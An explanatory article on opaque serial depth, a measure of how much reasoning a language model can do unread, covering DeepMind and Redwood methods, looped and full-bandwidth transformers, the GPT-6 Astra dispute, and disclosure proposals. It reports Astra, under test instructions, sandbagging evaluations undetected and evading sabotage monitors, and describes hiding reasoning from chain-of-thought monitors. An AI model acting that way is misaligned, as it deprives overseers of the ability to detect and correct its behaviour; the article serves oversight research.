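*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) breaks a model's computation into simple operations called gates, each taking at most two numbers. The gates form a *circuit*, whose depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that run in parallel add no depth, so the measure captures serial work and ignores the large amount of parallel work a transformer does.

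A circuit can add eight numbers in three rounds by adding them in four pairs, adding the four results in two pairs, and then adding the last two numbers. Adding n numbers this way takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Most of a language model's circuit depth comes from sums like this, because every layer multiplies long lists of numbers by tables of weights and adds up the products.

Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without a size limit, a giant table of answers to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit for any model. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so researchers write down one that computes the same function and report its depth as an upper bound.

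They then mark some points in the circuit as readable and measure the longest path between those points. If every written token counts as readable, the path restarts at each token, so the opaque serial depth is that of a single forward pass, regardless of the trace's length. If the model feeds hidden states back to itself, the path continues through all those steps. If it can also store hidden states in a lasting memory and build on them in later sessions, the architecture alone sets no limit on the depth.

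The Google DeepMind researchers tested Google's open Gemma 3 models and calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest they tested, Gemma 3 1B, and 11,662 for the largest, Gemma 3 27B. Their free software gives figures about 28% higher, but it runs in seconds and needs only a model's architecture, not a trained model.

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from its output at a given point. The other is to ask how far training optimised that output to imitate human writing or look good to people.

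### Redwood's conditions for a readable step

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the second approach in a version it published in September 2026 and later expanded into a paper. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a step as readable if it meets three conditions:

1. Pretraining taught the model to produce material that people can understand at this step. Text, program code and images all qualify.
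2. The model can output only items that got their meaning from pretraining, apart from a few with a meaning people assigned, such as a marker for the end of a text.
3. Developers have not changed the model so that it reads these items as a different kind of data.

The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could take a model that reasons in hidden states and add a natural language autoencoder that writes each state out as text and turns the text back into a state. The trace would look like English, but its only function would be to encode the hidden states.

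Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't break any of the conditions, even if they leave the text hard to read.

For a standard transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers each hidden state contains), S is the context length in tokens, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The width appears four times because each layer performs several sums in sequence over lists of about that length. The context length appears because attention adds up contributions from all earlier positions. The 17 covers shorter sums and single operations in a layer whose parts have typical proportions.

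In a model with 36 layers, a width of 4,096 (2¹²) and a context of 32,768 tokens (2¹⁵), each layer has a depth of 4 × 12 + 15 + 17 = 80, so the whole model has a depth of 36 × 80 = 2,880. Doubling the context adds only 36 to this, and doubling the width adds 144. Doubling the number of layers adds 2,880, so the number of layers affects depth far more than width or context length does.

If the same model reasons in 128 abstract tokens, the maximum in the IBM experiments, the path runs through all 128 steps because these tokens fail the second condition. The depth rises to about 128 × 2,880 = 368,640. Among open models with an ordinary chain of thought, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000. By this measure, a fairly small model that reasons in abstract tokens could do over 20 times as much hidden serial work as the deepest of those models.

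Figures from Google DeepMind and Redwood Research are not comparable, because Redwood allows each gate to do more. Redwood's figure for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's 4,490.

### Abstract tokens and garbled English

Under Redwood's conditions, abstract tokens count as opaque and garbled English counts as readable, although a person would struggle with both. The tokens count as opaque even though they come from a short, fixed list. The readable examples include the R1 trace in which "Sibelius" replaced part of a chemical's name, and "disclaim disclaim" in o3's reasoning.

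Sheffield and colleagues chose this because they wanted a figure that developers could determine before training. Developers can tell from an architecture and a training plan whether a model will have new symbols, but nobody can tell in advance whether reinforcement learning will garble its English. If legibility were a condition, a company might learn only after an expensive training run that its model had a high opaque serial depth. Redwood also worries that such a condition would encourage companies to train traces to look like clean English, which could make them less faithful. It expects illegible text to be easier to fix in models whose depth stays low.

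Because of this choice, the figure doesn't change when a model's language drifts. A company could truthfully report the same depth every year while its models' traces became useless to a monitor. Stepwise internalisation, which trains a model to do without its written steps, doesn't raise the depth either, because the model does the extra work within its existing layers.

Redwood's conditions can also count a step as opaque when there is evidence that people can read it. DiffusionGemma has a high depth under these conditions, although Engels and colleagues found that its intermediate guesses mostly resembled the final text. Redwood values work on decoding these steps, but doubts that decoding will fully replace a readable chain of thought and expects it to become less effective as models grow.

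Depth also doesn't measure how much information passes along the path. A step through an abstract token counts the same as a step through one of Coconut's hidden states, although the token carries far less information. Redwood Research discusses an alternative definition that would count any step with a small enough output as readable. Reasoning in abstract tokens would then have the same low depth as reasoning in English, while Coconut's depth would stay high. Redwood prefers its own definition, partly because abstract tokens could be hard to monitor despite their small capacity.

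Some unreadable operations add depth but are too simple to support meaningful reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers performs two normalisation procedures with a depth of about 100 each, for a total of about 12,200. Each procedure rescales 16 numbers and contains nothing that the model learned, so it could hardly be used for hidden planning. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition of depth and suggests that a better measure might give less weight to paths with little computation.

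The measure also doesn't capture a risk from groups of models. If each model in a group already reasons at length in hidden states, letting them exchange those states instead of text might add little depth but would greatly increase the total computation that nobody can read. Redwood therefore suggests tracking that total as well.

### Looped and full-bandwidth transformers

A *looped transformer* sends its hidden states through some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so it performs eight layers of processing with four layers of weights. Repeating layers helps less than adding new ones would, because it applies the same learned knowledge again, but it doesn't make the model larger.

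Looping adds hidden computation because the model writes nothing between rounds. If the 36-layer model ran through all its layers twice for every token, its depth would double to 5,760. A model with 72 separate layers of the same width would have the same depth, and nobody would say that the extra layers alone gave it a new language.

In both models, each pass still ends with an ordinary token, so the conventions of the written trace can stay the same. But the model can work out more before it needs to write. On the car problem, it might go straight from the question to "210 / 1.75" without writing the sentences in between. With many more rounds, it might write nothing until the answer, and its hidden states would then serve as an internal language.

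A small change to the design makes looping much more powerful. Normally, a layer can attend only to what the same layer stored at earlier positions. The paper Redwood cites for looped transformers also proposes letting different rounds share what they store. The first round at a new token could then use what the last round had computed at the previous token, so the unreadable path would continue from token to token and grow with the length of the text.

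Such a connection is the main feature of the *full-bandwidth transformer*, which Wang and colleagues proposed in August 2026. As Sheffield and colleagues describe it, the model writes ordinary text but also passes a continuous hidden state from each token to the next. The text can meet all three conditions for a readable step while the depth remains very high, because the longest path bypasses the text. A monitor that reads only the text might therefore miss most of the reasoning, even if the text is fluent English throughout.

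The table applies Redwood's rules to the same 36-layer model:

| How the model reasons | Forward passes on the longest unreadable path | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| English, clear or garbled | 1 | 2,880 |
| English, with every layer run twice per token | 2 | 5,760 |
| Six Coconut steps | 6 | 17,280 |
| 128 abstract tokens | 128 | 368,640 |
| Full-bandwidth design, over the whole context | 32,768 | 94 million |

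These figures are upper limits on how much reasoning could go unread, and a model may do less. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut hardly needed its six latent steps on logic puzzles, even though those steps make it deeper, by this count, than any open model with an ordinary chain of thought.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, Astra, with "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the claim came from one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". Fortune (2026) added that the method applied to only part of the architecture and could reduce the computing power needed for each prompt. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Redwood's depth measure, wrote that if the report was true, it might be the worst development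 for AI safety so far.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to Pachocki's statement. If the statement is correct, Astra is very different from a full-bandwidth transformer and still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems.

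The statement gives less information about how Astra compares with the models just before it, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth and later models may have been shallower. If GPT-4 had a depth of 10,000 and Astra's immediate predecessor had a depth of 7,000, Astra could reach 20,000, nearly three times its predecessor's depth. Sheffield and colleagues consider a two- or threefold increase possible.

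Redwood estimates that the depth of standard models will double every three to four years if recent growth in training continues. Astra came out about three and a half years after GPT-4, so it would roughly match that rate if it were twice as deep. But open models haven't become much deeper since GPT-4, with the recent exception of Kimi K3, so a doubling would still be unusual.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and reported that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected and sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes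 a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI asked Astra to hide its reasoning, so they show what the model can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers from this that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

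Nobody has established why monitorability fell. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributed the fall to more intelligent models and not to "architecture changes". A more capable model might well do more within each pass and control what it writes better, even with no extra depth. Redwood says that the cause is unclear but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. Both explanations could be true, especially if looping helped make Astra more capable.

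OpenAI could separate the two by training a pair of models that differ only in whether they loop and comparing their monitorability at equal ability. It has published no such comparison. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) several times up to 29 September, but the list of changes includes nothing about the architecture.

### Commitments on architecture and on monitorability

A company that wants to keep its models' reasoning open to oversight could promise not to build certain architectures, such as those above a given opaque serial depth. Or it could promise to use only models whose misbehaviour its monitors can catch in tests. OpenAI made the second kind of commitment in a system card, quoted by Gizmodo, which states that the company "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but the card does not specify the limit.

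A commitment on architecture takes effect before the company has spent money on training. Once an expensive model exists, the people who built it have strong reasons to interpret the test results generously, and returning to an older design would mean training again. An early limit also guards against harm that develops slowly. The first looped model might be only slightly harder to monitor than its predecessor, but each later version might get better at using the hidden computation. By the time the trend was clear, the company might depend on the design.

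Such a limit could also rule out a design that people would have learned to read, and it wouldn't stop a standard transformer from writing garbled or misleading English. It needs a threshold too, but looping has no natural cutoff, because two passes through 60 layers have about the same depth as one pass through 120, and a developer can increase the number of passes gradually.

A commitment on monitorability is closer to what overseers care about. It applies whatever the cause of the problem, and a developer can meet it by improving its monitors or its methods for decoding hidden states. But the test results depend on how hard the testers push the model to evade detection. With weak prompting, testers may miss an ability the model has, and heavy training may give it one it wouldn't otherwise have. Tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought to include, while people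 who read a chain of thought sometimes notice a problem they weren't looking for.

The two commitments work well together because a limit on depth gives researchers time to improve monitoring and decoding, and monitorability tests can detect drift that a depth figure doesn't reflect. A company could also let the tests override the limit, allowing it to build a deeper model if it first shows on smaller versions that monitoring still works. That would reduce the risk of banning a useful design, though results from small models may not hold for large ones.

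### Redwood's disclosure proposal

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report information rather than follow a fixed limit. They would regularly report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. They would include research prototypes that the public never sees, because a bad design is easier to abandon early. They would also report whether their agents share hidden states or store them in common memories.

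The companies would publish their evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, perhaps every six months. They would also let outside experts check the unredacted results and run their own experiments. Each company would state which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would change that view, how it weighs performance against monitorability, and roughly how much it invests in such designs.

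Model architectures are valuable trade secrets. Redwood accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property but argues that the public interest justifies it. To limit what companies disclose, it suggests that outside evaluators could verify a depth figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture, if employees also had a way to report false claims to them. Verification would then depend on the honesty and knowledge of the people interviewed, and a misleading figure could go undetected if few employees knew the full design.

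Companies could also make a model look shallower by finding a cleverer circuit for the same computation. To address this, Redwood proposes that companies publish their method, apply the same simplifications to an open model, and report their own model's depth as a multiple of the open model's. Pachocki's statement gave a ratio of this kind, but the comparison was with a secret model. If he had compared Astra with Gemma 3 27B, outsiders could have estimated Astra's depth from the ratio.

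Disclosure alone would not stop a company from building a model that nobody can monitor. Competitors might even follow if they learned that hidden reasoning had given a rival an advantage. But a company that wants to avoid such designs has little reason to hold back if it suspects that its rivals already use them, and it could check that suspicion against verified reports.
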